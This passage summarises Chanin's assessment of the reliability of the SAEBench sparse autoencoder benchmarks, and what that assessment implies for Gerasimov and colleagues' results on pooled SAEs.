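In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE benchmarks. Chanin measured how much scores changed when only the test's random seed changed, whether they tracked the known truth in artificial data, and whether they could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two tests of targeted editing, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. These are the two tests on which Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE did slightly worse than an ordinary one, so those results are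 weak evidence against pooling.
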